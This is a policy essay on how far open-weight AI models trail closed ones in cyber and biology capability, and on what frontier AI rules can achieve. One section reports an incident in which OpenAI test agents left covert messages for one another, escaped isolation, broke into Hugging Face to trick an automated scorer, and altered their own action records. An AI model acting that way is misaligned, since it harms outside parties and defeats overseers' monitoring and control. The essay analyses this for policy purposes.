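An attacker needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once if $p = 0.1$, but only two if $p = 0.7$. The estimate of 0.1 is very rough, though, because it comes from one success in ten runs, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

Repeated attempts are also easier in the simulation than in a real company. The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, while a real security team might lock the attacker out after the first clumsy attempt. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. This ability is well short of what the attacks that most concern legislators would require, and it is weak evidence of when an open-weight model could shut down a well-defended power company.

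The security firm Irregular found a similar pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 is the first open-weight model to solve a scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Kimi K3 had no verified success on Irregular's hardest tests, which require finding new flaws in real software. Closed models began making progress on CyScenarioBench with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The first open-weight solve came about seven months after that release.

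Remembered code can also inflate scores for finding flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that code the model remembered from training played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Remembering the clean version helps a model notice a planted change, but it helps much less with a real undiscovered flaw, because the remembered version contains that flaw too. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code in the same way, so the inflation affects both groups and may or may not change the lag between open and closed models.

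### Four months or seven for the same model

GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, brought open-weight models close to the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56 in the same number, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The lag in producing complete attacks, the hardest step, was therefore about four months.

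*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's own account. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and favours tighter control of such models, which is a reason to want outside confirmation, though the paper does include the point that the model can also help defenders. Its success rates can't be combined with those from the Kimi K3 test. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts, whereas the strongest models in the joint British and American test succeeded on almost half of the flaws, so the setups or the models must have differed.

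CAISI also estimated a lag of around four months for GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's cyber index put the lag at six to seven months. Epoch built the index by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can construct an exploit.

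Part of the disagreement may come from the starting date. Barry and Jaeho Lee published the finding on October 16. Counting back six to seven months from then gives mid-March to mid-April, close to the arrival of Mythos Preview and therefore to CAISI's answer. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before the jump.

The jump also makes any lag measured in months unstable. On Epoch's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If an open-weight model released in August scores slightly below Mythos Preview, the latest closed models it can match are from February, so it is six months behind. If it scores slightly above, it matches a model from April and is four months behind. A difference of a point or two, well within the error of most benchmarks, changes the lag by two months.

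| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Open-weight model | Cyber lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Success on 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Average progress in a simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Length of job a model can handle | open models in general | 5.7 months |
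| Irregular, dated from GPT-5.2 | First solved multi-stage scenario | Kimi K3 | about 7 months |
| Anthropic, in Kumari | Complete attacks on V8 | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | Overall cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Barry | Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

For cyber capabilities, four to seven months is a fair range for the lag in mid-2026. Whether the lag is longer on easy or hard tasks varies. GLM-5.2 was further behind in the long attack than on short tasks, but GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at the hardest step of ExploitBench while trailing by six to seven months on an average of many tests. For a legislator worried about one kind of attack, the lag on the test that most resembles it is a better guide than the midpoint of the range.

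### Biology

Testers can check by computer whether an exploit works and repeat the attempt as often as they like. Tests of biological capability rely on indirect measures because nobody can safely check whether a model's advice would produce a working pathogen.

The important measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with a search engine and other existing tools. Researchers can measure it in a trial by giving the model to one group of people but not another, then comparing how far each group gets on a harmless task that needs skills similar to those for a harmful one. Asking the model questions and grading its answers is much cheaper than running a trial. A high grade shows that the model has the relevant knowledge, but a novice may still be unable to apply that knowledge in a laboratory.

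Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on biology questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how that written protocols tend to leave out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, summarises the results. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risk.

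These results suggest that the best open-weight models had almost caught up on this kind of knowledge by the summer of 2025, when AISI was still measuring a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months. Open-weight developers may have been closer in biology than in cyber because much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers that any developer can train on. Or the test may have been too easy to separate the models, since all the leading ones scored near the expert level. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and they can't be converted into a lag in months. A gap of 1.2 points could mean a lag of a few weeks if closed models were improving quickly on the test, or a year if they had stopped improving.

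SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 come closer to measuring a lag for biology. The Next Web, relying on a TechCrunch report, wrote that the tests put the model "only a few months" behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. That estimate doesn't separate the two fields and is too imprecise to use in a calculation. SaferAI had the models do the tasks themselves, so the results also don't show how much a person would gain from using one.

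CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions to test its safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answer was correct, so a model that gave detailed but wrong instructions would look more dangerous than one that gave a short, accurate hint.

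The CAISI result still matters for a frontier AI rule because GLM-5.2 already answered more freely than the closed models, and someone who removed its trained refusals would probably get even more answers. How long a rule would work in biology therefore depends on when GLM-5.2 or a successor gives answers as useful as those the closed models withhold.

CAISI's capability tests give only weak evidence about the lag in biology. On FrontierScience, which has olympiad-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, Opus 4.8 scored 79.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%, each plus or minus about three points. Those gaps are small, but someone who can solve olympiad problems can't necessarily grow a virus, and the score combines biology with physics and chemistry.

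Company risk thresholds don't give a clear starting date either. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, took this as a sign that freely downloadable models with the same ability would soon follow. Adler, who had led tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, used the four months between o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 as an imperfect guide to how long that would take.

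That estimate applies a lag in general reasoning to biology, and the cyber results make that substitution doubtful. It also treats "could not rule out" as a measured level of ability. Anthropic was describing its own uncertainty, and an open-weight developer that runs fewer tests could fail to rule out the same thing about a much weaker model. By February 2026, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that ruling out its next threshold might soon become difficult or impossible.

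Adler also considers that Anthropic may have overestimated the danger. Few people want to cause mass harm, and laboratory materials may be harder to get than the knowledge. If materials are the main obstacle, a closed model's refusals prevent less harm than they seem to, and an open-weight model that catches up adds less risk.

To measure a biological lag in months, researchers would have to run the same uplift trial with a closed model and then with successive open-weight models, until one of them helped novices just as much. Each trial would need enough participants that a weaker model would be unlikely to appear equal by chance. The trials would also need to be quick, because if a trial takes six months and the lag is four, an open-weight model could match the closed one before the first trial ends.

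None of the comparisons by OpenAI, SaferAI and CAISI measures uplift or gives a biological lag in months. Anyone who uses them to put a lag of four or six months into a calculation about biological risk is using a figure for general or cyber ability. The gpt-oss scores are a reason to consider that the biological lag may be close to zero, at least for knowledge that a model can convey in writing.

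## What sets the lag, and how a rule can change it

Several causes produce the measured lag of four to eight months, and a frontier AI rule can change some of them. If a rule slows the developers who are catching up, it protects people for longer than the measured lag suggests. Slowing only the leaders shortens the measured lag, but attackers do not get the capability any sooner.

### Falling costs

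Training a model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year, because chips deliver more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this as two steps. An investment of $i$ dollars buys $f_h(i)$ operations, and an algorithm turns those operations into performance $p$:

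$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Both functions improve over time. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The computing power needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach new abilities. The leaders can therefore stay ahead indefinitely while each ability spreads to everyone else.

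The access effect matters more for how long a frontier rule works. A model that can break into hospital software remains just as dangerous after a better model exists, unless defenders use the better one. Pilz and colleagues add that the leaders' advantage shrinks where extra performance stops being useful.

Some old prices give a sense of the speed. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Both examples work out to a three- to fourfold fall per year. If costs fall by a factor of $g$ each year, a developer with $1/k$ of the leader's budget can afford the leader's model after

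$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years. With a tenth of the budget and $g = 3.5$, the wait is about 22 months. The lags that researchers measured in 2026 were only about a fifth to a third as long. Either costs have fallen much faster for recent language models than in these older examples, or the followers have other ways to catch up.

The lag may be close to zero for some dangerous abilities. AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took and a millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help with biological weapons. Many developers could afford to train such a tool from the start, and a rule with California's threshold would not cover it.

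### Chips

The tenfold budget gap in that calculation is realistic. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A shortage of chips limits the size of a developer's final training run. It also means the developer takes longer to learn which methods work, because most of a developer's computing budget goes to experiments.

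The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. This lengthens the lag, though probably by less than the size of the budget gap suggests, because the lag in the formula above depends on the logarithm of the budget ratio. Raising the leader's budget advantage from ten times to twenty times adds less than seven months to the 22-month lag.

Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies had not changed much and was unlikely to narrow within two or three years. American companies were building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and weak domestic production held back their Chinese rivals. Smuggled chips and rented cloud computers partly offset those limits. The leading developers could also extend their lead without more chips if their models speed up their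 research more than other developers' models do.

### Copied methods

A developer who works out how to build something new saves everyone else part of the effort. Leading companies have tried to keep more of that knowledge to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of that for GPT-4 in 2023. Still, others can often reconstruct a method once they know that it works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

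SemiAnalysis describes the lag as a cycle in which a closed developer pulls ahead with a new kind of model, then the others work out what it did and catch up. In its comparison, catching up has taken about half as long in each new era as in the one before. Open-weight models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis uses to mark the start of the era of AI agents. Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. Open-weight models took six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is from the same period as Opus 4.5.

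The halving can't go on for long. A developer that understood a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, and Epoch assumes for the sake of argument that training takes about three months. Copying also helps both sides, since closed developers can read everything open-weight developers publish. Epoch doubts that copied methods make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

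### Distillation

A developer can also train its model directly on answers collected from a rival's model, a technique called distillation. The dispute is over developers who do this against the rival's terms. Nobody objects to companies distilling their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which they do routinely.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and it says the developers went through resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within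 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the three companies through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. Its post gives totals and methods but no records that an outsider could check. Anthropic also competes with the three and has long supported chip export controls. It uses the accusation to defend those controls, arguing that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, but the number of exchanges doesn't establish this.

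Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places the accusation in a long argument over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. The Chinese government first responded directly in July, after Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both statements can be true only if the Chinese companies distill something other than American models. Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, repeated the charge on September 8 and recommended defences to American companies. The ministry responded a day later in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds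 to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

Epoch AI's independent but tentative estimate is that distillation may make a developer's computing power go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. When developers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, the results implied that computing power went several times further on a science test and several orders of magnitude further on a mathematics test. The large difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability. Another open model, Olmo 3, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training.

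Distillation also loses some capability, and smaller student models lose more. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Developers who want a model that reasons well across many tasks probably still have to train it themselves by trial and error.

Anthropic's figures, if correct, are much stronger evidence that distillation helped MiniMax than that it helped DeepSeek. Epoch estimates that about four billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to little more than one billion tokens if they were as long as MiniMax's. But DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to grade answers, and grades can be useful in training without taking up many tokens.

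Kimi K3 provides a possible test. It did well on general benchmarks but never gained full control of a target in the British and American exploit tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about exploits. That would explain the results, but a simpler explanation is that Moonshot may have put little effort into exploits. The timing also leaves room for doubt, because by SemiAnalysis's dates Fable had been public for only about five weeks when Kimi K3 came out, which is enough time to refine a model but hardly enough to build one.

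Even if blocked outputs held Kimi K3 back, they did not stop Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a month later, from coming close to Mythos Preview at complete attacks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in May Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. CAISI's four-month estimate for GLM-5.3 is shorter, and Epoch's six to seven months is at the low end of his range.

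### Theft and the decision to publish

Someone who steals a closed model's weights skips all of this work. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The thief gets the capability at once, but others can download it only if the thief publishes the weights or loses control of them. Because the weights exist before the developer releases the model, a leak could put a capability on the internet before paying customers have it.

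Any developer near the frontier can also end the lag for its own model by publishing the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Companies change their minds about publishing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Epoch AI noted that by April 2026 Meta had reportedly planned to keep its next model closed and then to offer open versions "eventually". Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example. If every capable developer stopped publishing weights, the lag would keep growing, however cheap training became.

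### Three rules on one calendar

The invented hospital-software example from the start shows how different rules change the lag. A closed model gains the dangerous ability and reaches the public on January 1, and an open-weight model with the same ability follows on July 1. Without a rule, attackers can use the closed model from January.

If a rule adds safeguards without moving the closed release, as the rule in that example did, the download date stays at July 1 and the measured lag stays at six months. The download date might move slightly later, because filters also remove some outputs a follower could have trained on, but this would barely delay a follower with its own hacking research.

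A rule that requires three months of testing before release delays the closed model from January 1 to April 1. If the open-weight developer works independently, it still publishes on July 1, so the measured lag falls from six months to three. The lag shrinks only because the closed model comes out later, so the change isn't evidence that open-weight developers sped up or that the rule backfired. If testing lasts longer than six months, the open-weight model comes out first and the lag is negative. From July 1 on, holding back the closed model no longer keeps the ability from anyone who can run the open one.

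A testing period may also have no effect, because developers already hold models back after training. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to SemiAnalysis. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as SemiAnalysis assumes, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable to the public. A 30-day government test conducted during those waits would not have delayed either release.

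Limiting who can use the closed model's outputs changes the follower's release date instead. Suppose the closed model still comes out on January 1, but only for customers whose identity the developer has verified. A follower that had counted on distilling it has to do more of the work itself and publishes on October 1. The measured lag grows to nine months, and this time the ability becomes downloadable three months later than it would have without the limit.

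| Rule | Closed model released | Ability downloadable | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | January 1 | July 1 | 6 months |
| Safeguards only | January 1 | July 1 | 6 months |
| Three-month delay, independent follower | April 1 | July 1 | 3 months |
| Limited outputs, dependent follower | January 1 | October 1 | 9 months |

The size of that last effect depends on how much work distillation saves. If it makes the follower's computing power go $s$ times further, the follower behaves as if the leader's advantage were $k/s$ instead of $k$. By the cost formula, cutting off distillation completely then multiplies the lag by

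$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln (k/s)}$$

whatever the yearly fall in costs. With a tenfold advantage and a current lag of six months, the lag would become about 8.6 months if distillation doubles the value of the follower's computing power, 11.5 months if it triples it and 20 months if it multiplies it by five. Epoch's "several-fold" is compatible with all three, so the evidence can't say whether ending distillation would buy less than three months or more than a year.

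In practice the gain would probably be near the lower end or below it. The calculation assumes that the rule stops all distillation, yet Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It also ignores other followers. If the rule pushed the release of a distilled model from July to October, but a developer that never used the closed model's outputs released a comparable one in August, the capability would become available for download only a month later. The rule would also require honest customers to prove who they are.

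Securing the weights lengthens the lag, as limiting outputs does, but only if someone would otherwise have stolen and published them. If a thief would have leaked the file on March 1, better security delays the download from March to July and increases the measured lag from two months to six. If no such theft would have happened, better security changes neither the download date nor the lag. The FRONTIER Act's cybersecurity duty for nonpublic weights is a measure of this kind.

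Real followers depend on closed models to different degrees, so the cases are not cleanly separate. Delaying a closed release also delays a developer that starts collecting the model's outputs on release day, as MiniMax allegedly did. With such a follower, a three-month testing period moves the closed release from January to April and the download from July to October. The measured lag stays at six months, although the rule has delayed the danger by three. To judge whether a rule is working, a legislator should therefore compare the date the ability becomes downloadable with a forecast of that date without the rule.

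A rule could also bring that date forward if testing costs and refusals push paying customers to open-weight developers, who would then have more money for chips. Business executives told Axios that companies were already turning to open-weight models because the flagship closed ones cost too much. This is evidence that customers switch because of price, but it doesn't show how many would switch because of a rule.

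### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

All three examples depend on someone publishing the open-weight model. In 2026, most of the open-weight developers closest to the frontier were Chinese, and by autumn the Chinese government was considering limits on publishing such models.

In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues trace Chinese developers' openness to late 2022, when American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT came within weeks of each other and the developers rushed to build their own models. Open weights helped them win users abroad against richer rivals. The approach also had support from President Xi Jinping, who called for encouraging open source at a conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the day after Kimi K3's release.

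The speech was less of a commitment than it sounded. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi went on to discuss risk and keeping AI controllable, and that Chinese policy regularly demands both development and security. Webster concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance them. Nine days before the speech, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China might decide its best models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

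On October 16, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporters would need a licence for the weights of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train (the number California also uses), has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of this size, and Alibaba has announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters. Within a year or two, most of the Chinese models that matter for the lag could be large enough to be covered by the proposal.

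Requiring a licence does not forbid publication, however. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for open-source releases. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson as saying that such exports could essentially go ahead as soon as the developer files for them. Developers have had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that a state broadcaster's social media account announced within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases. The announcement comes from the government's side, but anyone could check the releases by looking for the files.

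The easier treatment is not yet law. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, warns companies that they must already register, while the automatic licences depend on the final text. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the whole scheme a proposal. Thorbecke's opinion column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the scheme as a sign that Beijing isn't cutting off supply now but wants others to know that it can.

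The draft is strictest on the abilities that matter most to a frontier AI rule. It would prohibit exports of technology that automatically generates and disguises malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure or government systems. The automatic licences would not cover these exports, because they apply only to restricted technologies. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is restricted, not prohibited. A strong general model can do some of both, so whether it could be exported would depend largely on which category officials put it in.

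Developers had started to adjust before the rules were final. In November, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Alibaba had announced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI had reviewed GLM-5.3 for security and warned affected organisations before publishing it in August. Alibaba's decision may have had as much to do with business as with Beijing, since Epoch AI had noted in April that the company was leaning toward closed releases.

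Removing a model's hacking skills protects better than training it to refuse, because a user who strips out refusals recovers an ability the model already had, but would have to teach the model a skill it lacks. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called removing the skills a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but said no method completely eliminates a model's risk. If more developers remove hacking skills, the cyber lag could grow while the general lag stays short. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in Raschka's general measurement is therefore weak evidence of how far behind it was in hacking.

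Chinese developers will probably keep publishing strong models, while some hold back their largest ones or make them worse at cyberattacks. A US rule would then provide more time in cyber than the mid-2026 lags imply. That extra time would depend on decisions in Beijing and Hangzhou that Congress doesn't control and that could be reversed. A single company could undo the gain for everyone by publishing a model without weakening its cyber abilities. Open-weight models would remain available even if all Chinese developers stopped publishing them. By Raschka's December figures, falling back on Amazon's Ergo would have lengthened the general lag from about three months to at most about six.

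## Which risks return when open-weight models catch up

Whether a harm returns depends on what causes it. A criminal whom a closed model refuses to help can switch to an open-weight model as soon as an equally good one exists. When a company's own AI agents break out of a test, the causes are that company's model and its weak containment, which the availability of open-weight models doesn't change. A frontier AI rule therefore protects against the criminal only until the capability lag ends, but it can keep preventing breakouts for as long as the company obeys it.

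| Harm | Who or what causes it | Safeguards a rule can require | When an equally capable model can be downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Malicious users | Refusals, monitoring, bans | Most of the risk returns |
| Theft of weights | Spies, criminals, insiders | Security for unreleased weights | The old file is hardly worth stealing, but the next one is |
| Accidents in training and internal use | The developer's own models and mistakes | Containment, monitoring, incident reports | The developer's risk stays lower, but other people can have similar accidents |
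| Loss of control of a system ahead of every open-weight model | The system itself | Testing, limits on internal use, means of shutting it down | The same duties apply to the developer's next system |

California's law covers more than public releases. Under the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), catastrophic risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model.

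### Misuse by outsiders

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Once an open-weight model is as capable as a closed one, people can use it to get whatever the closed model's safeguards blocked.

How much capability people regain when open-weight models catch up depends on what they already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the same model adds different amounts of risk for a novice, an expert and a state, because they start with different skills, money and equipment. It cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. But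 in a 153-person laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether participants completed a multi-stage task.

If those results still hold for newer models, downloading an open-weight model could give a novice a much better plan but little more ability to carry it out. A well-equipped laboratory could use the plan. Hacking has no comparable physical step, so more of its risk returns when open-weight models catch up.

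### Theft of weights

SB 53 requires large developers' safety plans to cover how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

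Once people can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little from stealing the closed one. By then the developer will usually have a stronger model, which the same data centre security also protects. Money spent on making the old model refuse requests, however, loses most of its value when the lag ends.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that some measures, such as securing hardware supply chains, would probably take years. That is longer than any lag measured in 2026, so a legislature that waits for a dangerous model before requiring such measures will be too late to protect that model.

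### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. No outsider asked them to, and OpenAI had never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to May, when models in training began leaving messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. They also found a way onto the internet, despite OpenAI's attempts to isolate them. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared system. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cybersecurity tests, but the people in charge of the response did not know about the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several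 warnings.

The test had 898 hacking tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks rebuilt the message board, shared what they found and broke into Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, identified about 1,200 agents on the board and found that about 700 joined the attack. The two organisations concluded that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Some agents also altered the records of their own actions. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

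An equally capable open-weight model would have changed nothing here, because the same agents would have taken the same test on the same badly isolated computers. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight, but it suggests that a rule could prevent some accidents by requiring developers to monitor internal models as closely as public ones.

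California's law did not prevent this one, although it had been in force for six months and almost certainly covered OpenAI. According to Mayer Brown, a developer's plan must address catastrophic risk from internal use. Large developers must also send the state their assessments of that risk, normally every three months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company can meet both duties and still run a badly isolated test.

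OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in as a critical safety incident. Under the definition in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and neither was reported. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The altered records might meet that test.

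The break-in is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release. But it was far smaller than the catastrophes these laws target, so it is weak evidence of how likely such an accident is to kill anyone.

### Losing control of the most capable system

OpenAI eventually stopped its agents and quarantined the research model's weights, but a more capable system might find ways to keep running. If that system is ahead of every open-weight model, only its developer, a rival with a similar closed system, or someone who steals it can lose control of a system that capable. A rule that makes developers of such systems test them, limit their internal use and stay able to shut them down therefore reduces a risk that open-weight users cannot yet create.

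When open-weight models catch up with a closed system covered by the rule, its developer will normally have a stronger one, which the rule will also cover. This would change only if open-weight developers matched closed companies' newest models, including unreleased ones.

### Copies that nobody can shut down

But open-weight models can also raise the risk of losing control. OpenAI could quarantine its research model because it controlled the weights, but nobody can quarantine a model whose weights others have already copied.

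Casper and colleagues compare two other OpenAI models, the closed GPT-4o and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and that the updated model encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it more than three million times a month.

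Everyone who runs an open-weight model chooses their own precautions, and one careless operator may be enough to cause a serious accident. Bengio and colleagues add that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, which may include an ability to evade monitoring. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon be about as capable as its July agents. Someone could then repeat the accident with worse containment, and a US rule on closed developers would not cover them.

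This makes the world more dangerous, but it does not cancel the benefit of making closed developers safer. Let $c$ be the chance that closed developers cause a catastrophe by losing control of a model in a given year, and $o$ the chance that users of open-weight models do. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

$$1 - (1-c)(1-o)$$

A rule that lowers $c$ to $c'$ reduces that total by $(c-c')(1-o)$. For example, with invented values of 4% for $c$, 2% for $c'$ and 10% for $o$, the total falls from 13.6% to 11.8%. The rule still lowers it by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2 without open-weight models.

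Misuse differs from accidents because an attacker who is blocked from one model can switch to another. If OpenAI prevents an accident in its own test, that doesn't cause one at another company.

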